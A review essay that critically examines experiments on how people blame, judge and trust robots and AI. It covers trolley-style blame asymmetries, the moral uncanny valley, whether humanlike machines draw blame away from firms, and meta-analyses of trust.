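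A small but real effect would produce some of this unevenness. Komatsu and colleagues report that the asymmetry averaged *d* = 0.25 across a series of studies by Scheutz and Malle, with more than 3,000 Americans in total. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 500 people, divided among the four combinations of agent and decision. In Experiment 1, the groups that showed the asymmetry contained about 160 people, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance. Experiments this small often miss a real effect, and they tend to exaggerate its size when they detect it.

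An effect of appearance is even harder to detect. If a humanoid body eliminated the asymmetry entirely, showing this would take another 500 or so people across the four groups that pair the two robots with the two decisions. If it removed only half the asymmetry, showing this would take about 2,000. The experiment also used only one drawing of a mechanical robot and one of a humanoid, a problem that more participants would not solve. If something else about the mechanical drawing affected people, such as its posture or size, it would appear in the results as an effect of mechanical looks.

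### The AI without a body

In all three experiments, participants blamed the bodiless AI more for acting than for not acting, as they did the human. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that people blame a machine more like a person when it looks more human. The AI was the least humanlike of the four agents on the team's scale, so participants should have judged it least like the human.

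Malle and Scheutz admitted that they had no ready explanation. They suspected that a humanoid reminds people of a science fiction character, which they then judge as they would a person. They thought most people had no such picture of "an AI" and so relied on a general sense of right and wrong shaped by judgments of humans. That is possible, and chatbots have since given most people a much clearer picture of AI, so the same experiment might produce different results now. But if people can blame an agent as they would a human because they have no clear picture of it, then blaming the humanoid that way doesn't prove that they saw it as a kind of person. A simpler reading of the 2016 figures is that, of the four agents, people treated only the drawn mechanical robot unusually.

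Later work does not show that people always treat AI this way. According to the summary in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants in the drone-strike dilemma that Malle's team used in 2019 blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI equally for both.

We also can't tell from the 2016 measures what the drawings changed. Participants gave the two robots similar ratings on a scale that covered trust, reliability, intelligence and how well co-workers would like them, so a difference in liking does not explain the results. In Experiment 3, the drawings made no difference to ratings of how well robots can feel, deliberate and control themselves. But those questions were about robots in general, so they were unlikely to detect a change in how people saw the robot in the picture.

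Both the original team and other researchers have stated the claim more strongly than the data support. The same year, the team's own *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) described the finding as a reversal of moral judgments between a mechanical and a humanoid robot. In 2025, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers to the military, stated as background that humanlike design cues weaken the asymmetry. That sentence does not mention the *p*-value of .11 or the failed second experiment.

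A Bulgarian experiment with 159 people had the opposite result. In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg described a runaway mine trolley and three possible decision-makers. Cyril was a man. Keido was a robot of the year 2050 that looked, thought and felt exactly like a human but was made of inorganic material. MARK21 was an automated control system. Each sacrificed one worker to save five. Participants blamed Keido less than either Cyril or MARK21.

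The experiment cannot isolate the effect of looks, because the text described Keido as having both a human mind and a human appearance, and participants never saw the robot. Hristova and Grinberg also did not ask about an agent who stood by, so they could not measure the asymmetry. Still, if a human appearance reliably led people to blame a robot as they would a human, Keido should have received about as much blame as Cyril.

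### The asymmetry in Japan

There is better evidence for the asymmetry itself than for the effect of appearance on it. Komatsu and colleagues tested the mine dilemma in Japan, where an earlier study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern, though that study differed from the American one in several ways. Their first experiment gave 503 people a translated version of the original story. Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for switching the train (36.3 and 38.3 points), but they blamed the robot more for not switching it (30.4 points, against 22.0 for the human). The asymmetry was small (*d* = 0.18, *p* = .06), but the evidence was stronger that people blamed the robot more for not acting (*d* = 0.30).

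Their second experiment ran in both countries at once, with the chute version of the story and 1,134 people in the final analysis. Overall, participants gave the human 14.3 points of blame and the robot 23.7 for leaving the chute closed, and blamed the two nearly equally for opening it. The effect size for the gap in blame for inaction was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where the gap was not statistically significant on its own. The American pattern was therefore clearer in Japan than in the United States. In both countries, people who had said that the sacrifice was permissible and then read that the agent had refused to make it gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human.

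Among participants in this experiment who read about a robot, 18.7% of Japanese and 25.1% of Americans denied that it was a proper target of moral judgment. Japanese participants were more likely to think the sacrifice was permissible for a robot than for a human, while Americans made no such distinction.

In the second experiment, Komatsu and colleagues also showed participants six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined while reading. Japanese participants chose machine-like pictures more often than Americans did, but participants' choices were unrelated to how much blame they gave. If a mechanical image produces the asymmetry and a humanlike one removes it, choice and blame should have been related. This is weak evidence against that idea, because participants chose after reading the story, and many may have had no clear image until they saw the pictures.

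### Explanations for the asymmetry

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might hold a robot to a different standard, and a humanlike body would matter more under some than others. Malle and Scheutz suggested in 2016 that people see a mechanical robot as a rational calculator, untroubled by guilt or reputation, which may compare how many lives are at stake and act on the result. On this view, a human face or body makes the robot seem less coldly calculating.

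Komatsu and colleagues prefer to explain the difference by how easily people can put themselves in the agent's place. Most people can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill someone, so they forgive a person who does nothing. They find it harder to imagine a robot freezing, so its inaction looks like simply a failure. A humanoid body might make people more forgiving if it makes the robot's hesitation easier to imagine. This account also explains why the difference in Komatsu's data appears when the agent does nothing.

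*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) builds on more than 80 earlier randomised experiments, which found that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The 2022 study varied how much agency (the ability to plan and choose) and experience (the ability to feel) machines were described as having. People judged machines more as they judge humans when the machines were described as having more agency, but not when they were described as having more experience. This suggests that a humanoid body would bring humanlike blame to the extent that it makes a machine seem able to plan and choose. An android's skin and hair would add little, since they may suggest feeling more than planning.

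People sometimes prefer a robot to save fewer lives. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 people, a rescuer had to choose whom to save from an accident, and doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident. The pattern appeared again in a web survey of about 19,000 people. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people found either choice acceptable from a human lifeguard. So they seem to hold robots to a stricter rule than humans, but the rule depends on the situation. They may expect robots to save the most lives only when the alternative is to do nothing.

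### The moral uncanny valley

Malle's team asked whether blame for a robot becomes more like blame for a human as the robot becomes more humanlike. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021), from Helsinki, instead examines whether people think worse of a choice when an eerie, almost human agent makes it.

The study used four pictures: a man; Honda's Asimo, a humanoid that is plainly a machine; Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*; and "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. In earlier tests, people had found iClooney very creepy, Sonny somewhat creepy and the other two not creepy. Participants read several life-and-death dilemmas with one of the pictures beside them, and rated how moral the agent's decisions were on a scale from 1 to 7. For half of the participants, the agent always made the sacrifice, and for the other half it always refused.

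In the first study, 150 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, rated the decisions of Sonny and iClooney on average about 0.7 points less moral than those of the man and Asimo. That is a sizeable gap, but the eight groups had only about 19 people each, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 points. In the second study, with 398 people online, the gap was about 0.4 points, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. People disliked the eerie agents' decisions whether or not the agents made the sacrifice.

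People judged Asimo's choices much like the man's, which suggests that a general dislike of machines making moral decisions does not explain the lower ratings of Sonny and iClooney. The study cannot show whether people rated those two lower because they were eerie or because it was hard to tell what they were. Laakasuo and colleagues noted that iClooney was the creepier of the two but did no worse than Sonny, as one might expect if people mainly react to an agent that fits no category. How capable the robots seemed does not appear to explain the gap, since earlier ratings of their agency were similar (4.32 for Asimo, 4.61 for Sonny and 4.33 for iClooney).

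Sonny is a film character and iClooney is a digital blend, so none of this evidence involves real androids. Some participants may have recognised Sonny, though Laakasuo and colleagues doubted that this affected the results, because people rated Sonny and iClooney about the same.

### The 2023 follow-up

Laakasuo returned to the question in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, using full-length photographs of real robots and a real person. He preregistered his analysis plan. Of the four robots, Robot 2 was the pleasant-looking one. Robot 4, an android associated with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, was the creepiest, followed by Robot 3, which looked very mechanical. The 624 participants judged the agent's choices in dilemmas in which someone must personally kill one person to save others, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

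People rated the sacrifice about a third of a point less moral when Robot 3 or Robot 4, the two creepy robots, made it than when Robot 2 or the human did (*p* = .03). When the agent refused to make the sacrifice, the pattern reversed, and people rated the refusal about a third of a point *more* moral when it came from one of the creepy robots (*p* = .02). Laakasuo had not predicted this reversal.

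The reversal weakens the 2021 finding. Laakasuo and colleagues combined sacrifices and refusals in their analysis and reported that people think less of an eerie agent's choices in general. Combining them in the 2023 data gives a difference of almost exactly zero, because the two effects cancel. The 2023 data support only a narrower claim, that people approve less when a creepy robot kills for the greater good and more when such a robot declines to. That claim rests on one experiment with about 62 people per group and *p*-values not far below .05.

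Laakasuo also tested whether creepiness or perceived mind could explain the two effects. Before the dilemmas, participants had rated how creepy the agent looked and how much mind it seemed to have, and he adjusted the results for each rating separately. After he adjusted for creepiness, the valley for sacrifices was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .17), but the opposite pattern for refusals remained. Adjusting for perceived mind changed neither effect much, which he took as a sign that perceived mind does not drive the moral uncanny valley.

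Creepiness seems to account for more of the valley than perceived mind does, but only for part of it. On the measure Laakasuo used for this analysis, adjusting for creepiness reduced the valley from 1.08 to 0.74, or by about a third, while adjusting for perceived mind reduced it to 0.99. The effect began with a *p*-value of .03, so quite a small reduction was enough to make it lose significance. Everyone also rated how creepy, likeable, trustworthy and moral the agent looked before judging what it did, which may have helped to produce the effect by inviting people to connect the two.

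Much of the 2023 result came from the mechanical-looking Robot 3, which people rated lowest of any agent when it made the sacrifice and highest when it refused. Robot 4, the creepiest and most humanlike machine, had a weaker effect. An uncanny valley effect should be strongest for a machine that is almost human, so the pattern looks more like a reaction to an unpleasant robot than to a nearly human one.

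Laakasuo then compared the ratings of the decisions with what participants had expected of each agent. At the start, participants had rated how moral each agent looked, placing the android lowest and the human highest. The human who made the sacrifice fell furthest below expectations, and the android that made it was the only agent to match them. The two creepy robots did best against expectations when they refused. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent with a low initial rating has more room to exceed it. But it does suggest that a robot's looks may affect people's judgment by changing what they expect of it.

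In a second study, 221 people at the Espoo library judged similar dilemmas beside a computer-generated human face, a robot face or one of two blends of them. The study found no uncanny valley. Laakasuo concluded that the effect requires photorealistic images that people find uncanny, and an earlier study had also failed to find a valley with these faces. But his data do not rule one out. The estimated gap was 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.41, which includes the gap of a third of a point found with the photographs. Participants also did not reliably judge sacrifices differently from refusals, although that difference had been very large in the online study with photographs. This suggests that the library study was not very sensitive.

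### Why the two groups disagree

People judged the choices of Malle's drawn humanoid and Laakasuo's Asimo, both plainly machines with a human shape, roughly as they judged a man's. But the findings on mechanical-looking robots conflict. In 2016 people excused the mechanical robot more than the human for sacrificing one person to save many, whereas in 2023 they condemned the mechanical-looking Robot 3 more than any other agent for the same kind of choice.

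| | Malle and Scheutz | Laakasuo and colleagues | *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Switch or chute, worked from a distance | Agent personally involved in the killing | Agent personally involved in the killing |
| Question | How much blame does the agent deserve? | How moral was the decision? | How moral was the decision? |
| Images | Artist's drawings | Pretested pictures, including a film android and a blend | Photographs of real robots and a person |
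| Most unusual treatment | Mechanical robot | Near-human agents | Mechanical-looking robot |

Laakasuo thinks the type of dilemma is the most likely explanation. Pulling a switch is impersonal and pushing someone off a bridge is not, and people may want different things from a robot in the two cases. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, provide some evidence against this. In one study, participants judged a human or an AI in both situations. They blamed the AI more than the human for acting in the switch case and blamed the two equally in the footbridge case. The type of dilemma did matter, but the switch result is the opposite of Malle's, and the footbridge case didn't show the extra condemnation that Laakasuo's explanation depends on.

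Malle's group has also tried harsher stories. The chute in Komatsu's second experiment drops a worker onto the tracks to his death, and people still blamed a robot more than a human for standing by. Scheutz and Malle tested an even harsher story, in which the agent deliberately uses one person as a means to save four, whereas the single death in the original story was a side effect. In all of these stories, though, the agent acts through a machine rather than pushing anyone by hand.

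Whether people are asked about blame or wrongness probably matters more than Laakasuo suggests. He argues that ratings of blame and ratings of a decision's morality usually agree, so the choice between them should not reverse a result. But in the three 2016 experiments, the same participants judged both, and the asymmetry appeared in blame in two experiments but did not reliably appear in wrongness in any.

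Small changes in wording can matter as much as either of these. In the first mine experiment, mentioning the victim was enough to remove the asymmetry. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports a similar effect with humanoid robots, in stories about the good or bad side effects of a decision. In the original version, people held a human more responsible for bad side effects than for good ones. When the researchers removed descriptions of what the agent was thinking and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed and was the same for humans and robots. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), which also reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that earlier results on blaming artificial agents were mixed and depended strongly on context. Some studies report less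 blame for machines than for humans, and others the same or more.

The remaining issue is the images. According to Laakasuo, Malle told him in 2023 that artists' depictions of robots do not seem to work in this kind of study, while photorealistic ones do. Malle's best-known result on appearance came from an artist's drawings. If he is right about drawings, the 2016 finding that people judged the mechanical robot unusually needs another test, with photographs of several mechanical and several humanoid robots and far more than 40 people per group.

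## Does a humanlike machine draw blame away from the people behind it?

The experiments on runaway trains measured how much blame people thought the robot deserved. After a real accident, people also want to know who will answer for it. If a two-legged delivery robot knocks someone down, a witness might also blame the employee who was monitoring it, the company that owns it or the firm that built it. A humanlike body could make the witness blame the robot more without making them blame any of the others less. Writers on the subject often treat these as one question, as though any blame placed on a machine must be taken off a person.

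Blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, a pharmacist overlooks the mistake and a nurse gives the injection, the patient can blame all three fully. Compensation is different because the patient's losses add up to a certain sum, so the more one party pays, the less remains for the others to pay.

A questionnaire's format can assume either that blame is a fixed total or that it can grow. Some researchers ask participants to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, so any share given to the machine has to come from someone else. This format can show whose share shrinks when the machine's grows, but not whether anyone would be blamed less if participants could assign more blame overall. Other researchers have participants rate each party on its own scale, so every party can score high.

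### Accidents with robots and machines

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, used separate scales. In their first experiment, 145 people each read eight short accident reports from a set of 24, with settings that included surgery and cleaning. In one report, a worker at a car factory is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that a machine is moving goes through the worker's shoulder. Some participants read about "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others about "a fabrication machine", and the rest of the text was the same.

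On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine. They also rated a manager directly responsible for employees' safety, whose blame was only 0.03 points higher when the accident involved a robot (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). Even at the low end of that interval, the manager's blame would have fallen by less than a third of the extra blame the robot received. In a second experiment with 143 people, the gap between robot and machine was slightly larger (0.35 points). Participants rated both as having almost no capacity to feel, so perceived feeling cannot explain why they blamed the robot more.

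In the third experiment, 282 people read about ABTAC, an armed humanoid robot. One description gave it better sensors and less human supervision than the other. During a raid to capture a terrorist, the robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl died. People blamed the more sophisticated version more (3.53 against 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer equally (about 5.0), and the technician operating the robot almost equally (4.73 against 4.90). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so a small drop in blame for the technician remains possible.

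In that experiment, blame for the robot had a weak negative correlation with blame for the officer (−0.16) and none with blame for the technician (0.00). Blame for the officer and blame for the technician were positively correlated (0.63). This suggests that people were not dividing a fixed amount of blame, because those who blamed the robot heavily should then have blamed the humans noticeably less.

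People may shift blame between humans more readily than between humans and machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers told participants a story about an AI and its user, then added the AI's developer. Participants rated the user as less causally responsible once the developer appeared, though the drop was significant in only one of the story's two versions. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They still held the developer causally responsible when the AI played a leading part.

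### Giving the AI a personality

The strongest claim that blame shifts from people to the machine comes from *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), which reports three studies. The first measured how much mind people saw in an AI but did not try to change it. Each of 180 people read three stories based on real cases, such as one in which a photo app's AI labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind and divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

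People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3.0 less for the company, with no reliable change for the programmer or the government. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who already blame an AI may credit it with more of a mind to justify blaming it.

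The other two studies varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have by randomly giving it a personality or leaving it plain. In Study 2, with 163 people, an AI decided which medical workers would get COVID-19 vaccines first. The version with a personality was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. In Study 3, with 101 people, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The version with a personality was Tony, who plays the guitar, understands his situation and makes intentional decisions. Neither study showed participants a body. The table gives the average answers. People in Study 2 rated each party separately from 1 to 7, while those in Study 3 divided 100% among the parties.

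| Party | Study 2, plain AI (1–7) | Study 2, AI with a personality (1–7) | Study 3, plain AI (%) | Study 3, AI with a personality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Company's AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31.0 | 30.1 |

In Study 2, where people could blame everyone as much as they liked, the personality raised blame for the AI (*p* = .02). It did not lower blame for anyone else, and blame for the company and the programmer rose, though not reliably. In Study 3, the company's share fell by about six points, but the programmer's did not fall. The evidence for the company's loss is also weaker than it looks, because Joo's *p*-values (.04 for the AI's gain and .045 for the company's loss) come from one-sided tests, which count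 only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, both would be about .09.

The paper nonetheless concludes that seeing a mind in an AI "diminishes accountability" for the company. A narrower claim fits the data better, that seeing a mind in an AI may reduce the company's share when people have to divide a fixed total of blame. Joo suggests that this is because a company's part in a decision is vague, while a programmer's is obvious. The discussion section is more careful than the conclusion and includes a warning that the result depends on how the researcher asks about blame.

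Even if the correlation in Joo's Study 1 is causal, a humanlike body that led people to rate a machine's mind one point higher on the seven-point scale would lower the company's share of the responsibility by only three percentage points, from about 35% to 32%. One point is more than Tay's or Tony's personality added (0.7 and 0.8 points).

### Can a robot be reckless?

Blame usually depends on what someone knew. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind behind an offence *mens rea*. One example is recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk of harming others. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people think a robot can have a guilty state of mind. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied by version. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting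 company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain washed the danger away. This made twelve groups of about 43 people.

Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew it would pollute the water as that the employee or the company did. When the researchers offered weaker wordings, such as that the robot "had information", or "knew" in quotation marks, participants did not prefer them for the robot. They judged its action just as wrong as the others'. For all three, knowing about the risk mattered far more than whether anyone fell ill.

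The exception was blame after harm. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and even less than a robot that had taken the same risk without causing harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can take responsibility. But the survey asked only about Jarvis and not about the farming company that used the robot, so it could not show where the blame went. The effect is also fragile, with *p* = .047 when the robot knew of the risk and .078 when it didn't, and it fits poorly with the earlier finding that people judge machines mainly by outcomes.

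In a companion experiment reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart did ask 347 people about the company. They gave the farm robot one of three levels of ability. The simplest robot had concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. The middle one also had those concepts and could guess what people were thinking. The third had something like emotions as well. People blamed the simplest robot clearly less than the middle one, but they blamed the middle and emotional robots about equally. As in the robot-accident experiments, the capacity to understand increased blame, and adding feelings changed little.

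Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from the company to a sophisticated robot, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = .055 for the differences in blame for the company). Judgments of how wrong it was to let Jarvis run the fields differed more clearly, and people thought it worst with the simplest robot. They may have been judging the company's choice of equipment rather than transferring blame, since handing a farm to a machine that has no concept of pollution looks careless in itself.

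### Separating the body from the rest

A humanlike robot usually differs from a plain one in several ways at once. It may have a face, a voice, a name and a reputation for acting on its own. Most studies so far changed the machine's name, label or described abilities without showing a body, so we can't tell from them what a humanlike body would add.

A robot's behaviour can affect how much people blame it even when its body stays the same. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, showed 63 people seven videos of NAO failing at simple tasks. In one version, the robot tries to put a toy giraffe in a box and drops it. In the other, it picks up the giraffe properly and then throws it away. On a five-point scale, participants rated the robot's blame at 2.04 when it seemed not to try and 1.55 when it seemed unable to succeed. However, they were no angrier with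 the robot that seemed not to try, and no keener to put it away or sell it. The researchers acknowledge that the robot that threw the toy was also less predictable, which might explain the difference in blame.

Results are less consistent for robots that seem to have feelings. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a NAO robot told the mine-train story as its own experience and admitted that it had not flipped the switch, so four people died. In one version it reported this flatly, and in the other it looked down, its eyes glowed blue and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants saw the emotional robot as more capable of both feeling and planning. The experiment ran online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, then in a laboratory with another 106 people in the Netherlands.

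In the online studies, the amount of feeling people saw in the robot was somewhat linked to how much punishment they thought it deserved, but not reliably to how much blame. The laboratory study found no link to either. The title therefore refers to what predicted people's answers, not to a preference for punishment over blame. Average ratings out of 7 were higher for blame than for punishment, at 3.13 and 2.64 among the Americans and 2.59 and 2.18 among the Dutch. The direction of the link is also unclear. The paper's abstract ties punishment to a robot's lack of feeling, but in an exploratory analysis of the American data, people who saw more feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more. None of the three studies asked about the people who built the robot or sent it into the mine.

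A voice and a name can even reduce blame. In 2014, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The Mind in the Machine*. Some drove an ordinary car, some drove a car that could steer and control its speed, and some drove the same self-driving car with the name Iris and a recorded woman's voice. Near the end of the second drive, another car pulled out and hit them, and the crash was clearly the other driver's fault.

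On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much mind a car seemed to have, people gave the ordinary car 2.6, the self-driving car 5.9 and Iris 7.3. Overall trust rose in the same order, and was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris than for the nameless self-driving car. That difference came mostly from physical reactions. People riding with Iris looked less startled by the crash and their heart rates rose less, but they didn't report significantly more trust on the questionnaire (*p* = .14). General Motors paid for part of the research.

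After the crash, people blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car, by a bit under half a standard deviation (*p* = .03). Waytz and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a driver who seems competent looks even less at fault when someone else has plainly caused the accident. This may explain why the result differs from Joo's, where the AI itself had done the wrong thing. The blame score averages responsibility and punishment for the car, its engineers and the company that made it. The name and voice could therefore have reduced blame for all three, but the published figures don't show whose blame fell. Autonomy increased blame, since people blamed both self-driving cars considerably more than the ordinary one.

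There is less direct evidence about the body. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes two relevant experiments. In one, by Hinds and co-workers, people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. In the other, by Kim and Hinds, people gave more blame, or more credit, to a robot that acted on its own, even when its independence had nothing to do with the task. A humanlike body and visible autonomy may therefore each increase the blame a robot receives. Malle's mine drawings also varied the body, but people rated only the agent that made the decision. No experiment in this research varies a robot's body and measures how much blame is left for its operator, owner and maker. Dawtry and Callan say future studies of this question should test the robot's appearance, among other things.

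Until someone runs that experiment, the answer has to be inferred from separate findings. A humanlike body makes people see somewhat more mind in a machine, and seeing more mind makes them blame the machine somewhat more. Blame for the people behind it then changes little or not at all, unless the questionnaire forces it to. Each effect is modest, so a humanlike body probably takes little blame away from anyone. This inference assumes that mind inferred from a body affects blame in the same way as mind suggested by a written description, which nobody has checked.

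### Could a firm hide behind its robot?

In 2020, Stanford's hospital included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, though many residents were treating patients with the disease. Some administrators and staff working remotely were included. Joo recounts that the hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and that some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". The leaders were able to blame the algorithm even though it had no body or name.

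Some researchers worry that more humanlike products would make it easier for companies to escape blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies might do so by attributing failures to their AI "agent". *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people see a surprising amount of moral agency in some AIs, and argues that design choices which suggest a mind can alter moral judgments. A humanlike body might also shift blame by changing the explanations people expect. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, people expected more humanlike explanations from robots that looked more human. If a humanoid explains an accident by describing what it saw and meant to do, listeners may not think to ask who tested its brakes. This is speculation, but an inexpensive experiment could test it.

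People who work with a machine have a self-interested reason to blame it. Joo cites research on joint decisions in which people took responsibility for good outcomes but blamed the AI for bad ones. This motive doesn't depend on the machine looking human, but the excuse may be easier to believe when the machine looks as if it could have chosen otherwise.

The shift of blame matters most when a fixed sum of money is at stake. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two of four cases involving generative AI. In one case, the AI had cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos for a fake kidnapping scam. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI, and 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and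 cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Some of the AI's share of the blame often went to the victim or the user as well as the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The victim can therefore end up bearing some of the blame that people put on a machine, even if the court ignores the machine entirely. The cases involved no robots, so the experiment can't show whether a humanlike body would make people blame the AI more. With service robots in shops and hotels, people may also blame the customer, as the title of *Users taking the blame?* (Meyer, Schwede and colleagues, 2023) suggests.

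The main reply to this worry is that many people won't blame a machine at all, and the rest don't blame it much. Nearly two thirds of the mock jurors assigned no fault to the AI. In Joo's studies, the AI's average share of the blame never rose above about 10%, and the company's was always at least twice as large. Dawtry and Callan found that people always blamed the humans responsible for a robot much more than the robot. A firm that publicly blamed its robot would probably persuade few people.

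The reply has limits, because people's refusal depends partly on what the machine does. In the videos of NAO failing, 44% of the answers flatly denied the robot any humanlike trait or response when it seemed unable to do the task, but only 26% did so when it seemed not to try. Shares of blame for Tony also varied widely around their 10% average, and on a jury a few people who blame the machine heavily can affect the verdict. Meeting a robot in person may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In the Dutch laboratory study, the feelings people saw in NAO were unrelated to how much they blamed it. But in an earlier experiment that van der Woerdt and Haselager describe, a humanoid robot misjudged people's performance in a game and cost them a $20 prize, and 65% of them held it morally accountable to some degree.

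There is also some evidence that autonomy shifts blame towards the manufacturer. In studies of self-driving cars that Dawtry and Callan review, automation led people to blame the person in the driver's seat less and the company that made the car more. They blamed the car itself more than an ordinary car but less than a human driver.

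## Does a humanlike form make people trust a machine more?

People decide whether to trust a machine before an accident and judge blame afterwards. A pedestrian who steps out in front of the delivery robot, for example, trusts it to stop. Companies have a reason to seek that trust, because customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, as Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour (2026) note in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*. Many firms hope that a head and a face will help. People tend to like machines that seem humanlike to them, and to say they would use them, but the link between seeming humanlike and being trusted is weaker and varies far more from study to study.

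### Trust, liking and reliance

Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in an uncertain situation. "Zero-history HRI" means human-robot interaction in which the person and the robot have never met. Banks also distinguishes between trust in a robot's performance (whether it is reliable and capable) and trust in its morals (whether it is sincere and ethical). For example, a customer may be sure that a delivery robot would never cheat anyone but still doubt its brakes.

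Liking is how pleasant people find a machine, and willingness to use it is what they say they would do. Reliance is what they actually do, such as following the machine's advice or leaving it to work unwatched. These do not always go together. A shopper may find Pepper charming and gladly ask it for directions, yet refuse to take medicine from it. In the driving simulator, Iris's name and voice calmed people physically but did not reliably raise the trust they reported.

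More trust isn't always better. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that people who trust a robot too much rely on it for things it does badly, or ignore it for so long that they lose track of what it is doing. They also write that people who trust it too little stop using it or take over sooner than they need to.

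One military bomb disposal unit called its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. An armed robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly. Neither robot looked like a person. The soldiers' distrust of SWORD seems justified, given those faults.

If a friendly face makes people trust a machine more, that helps them only when the machine's advice is more accurate than their own judgment. Suppose people answer a question correctly 75% of the time on their own, and a friendly face leads them to take a machine's advice in ten more cases out of every hundred. They gain 1.5 correct answers per hundred if the machine is right 90% of the time, and lose 1.5 if it is right 60% of the time.

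### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock and colleagues found 29 studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010, ten of which reported usable correlations. A robot's performance, including how often it failed or raised false alarms, correlated with trust at 0.34. Its other attributes, a group that included anthropomorphism, personality and physical closeness, correlated less strongly. Differences between people (0.09) and between settings (0.11) had no reliable link with trust. The figures are rough because there were so few studies. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an update based on more research, supports the same division into robot, person and setting, and adds factors to each.

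*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used much more data, combining 108 samples totaling 11,053 people from research on physical robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. The table shows how strongly people's sense that a machine was humanlike correlated with their other opinions of it. The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation in about 80% of settings.

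| Opinion of the machine | Results pooled | People | Average correlation | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 27 | 3,568 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Willingness to use it | 30 | 2,160 | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Feeling safe with it | 22 | 1,952 | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Trust | 24 | 2,365 | 0.19 | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| Rapport | 27 | 5,455 | −0.07 | −0.69 to 0.55 |

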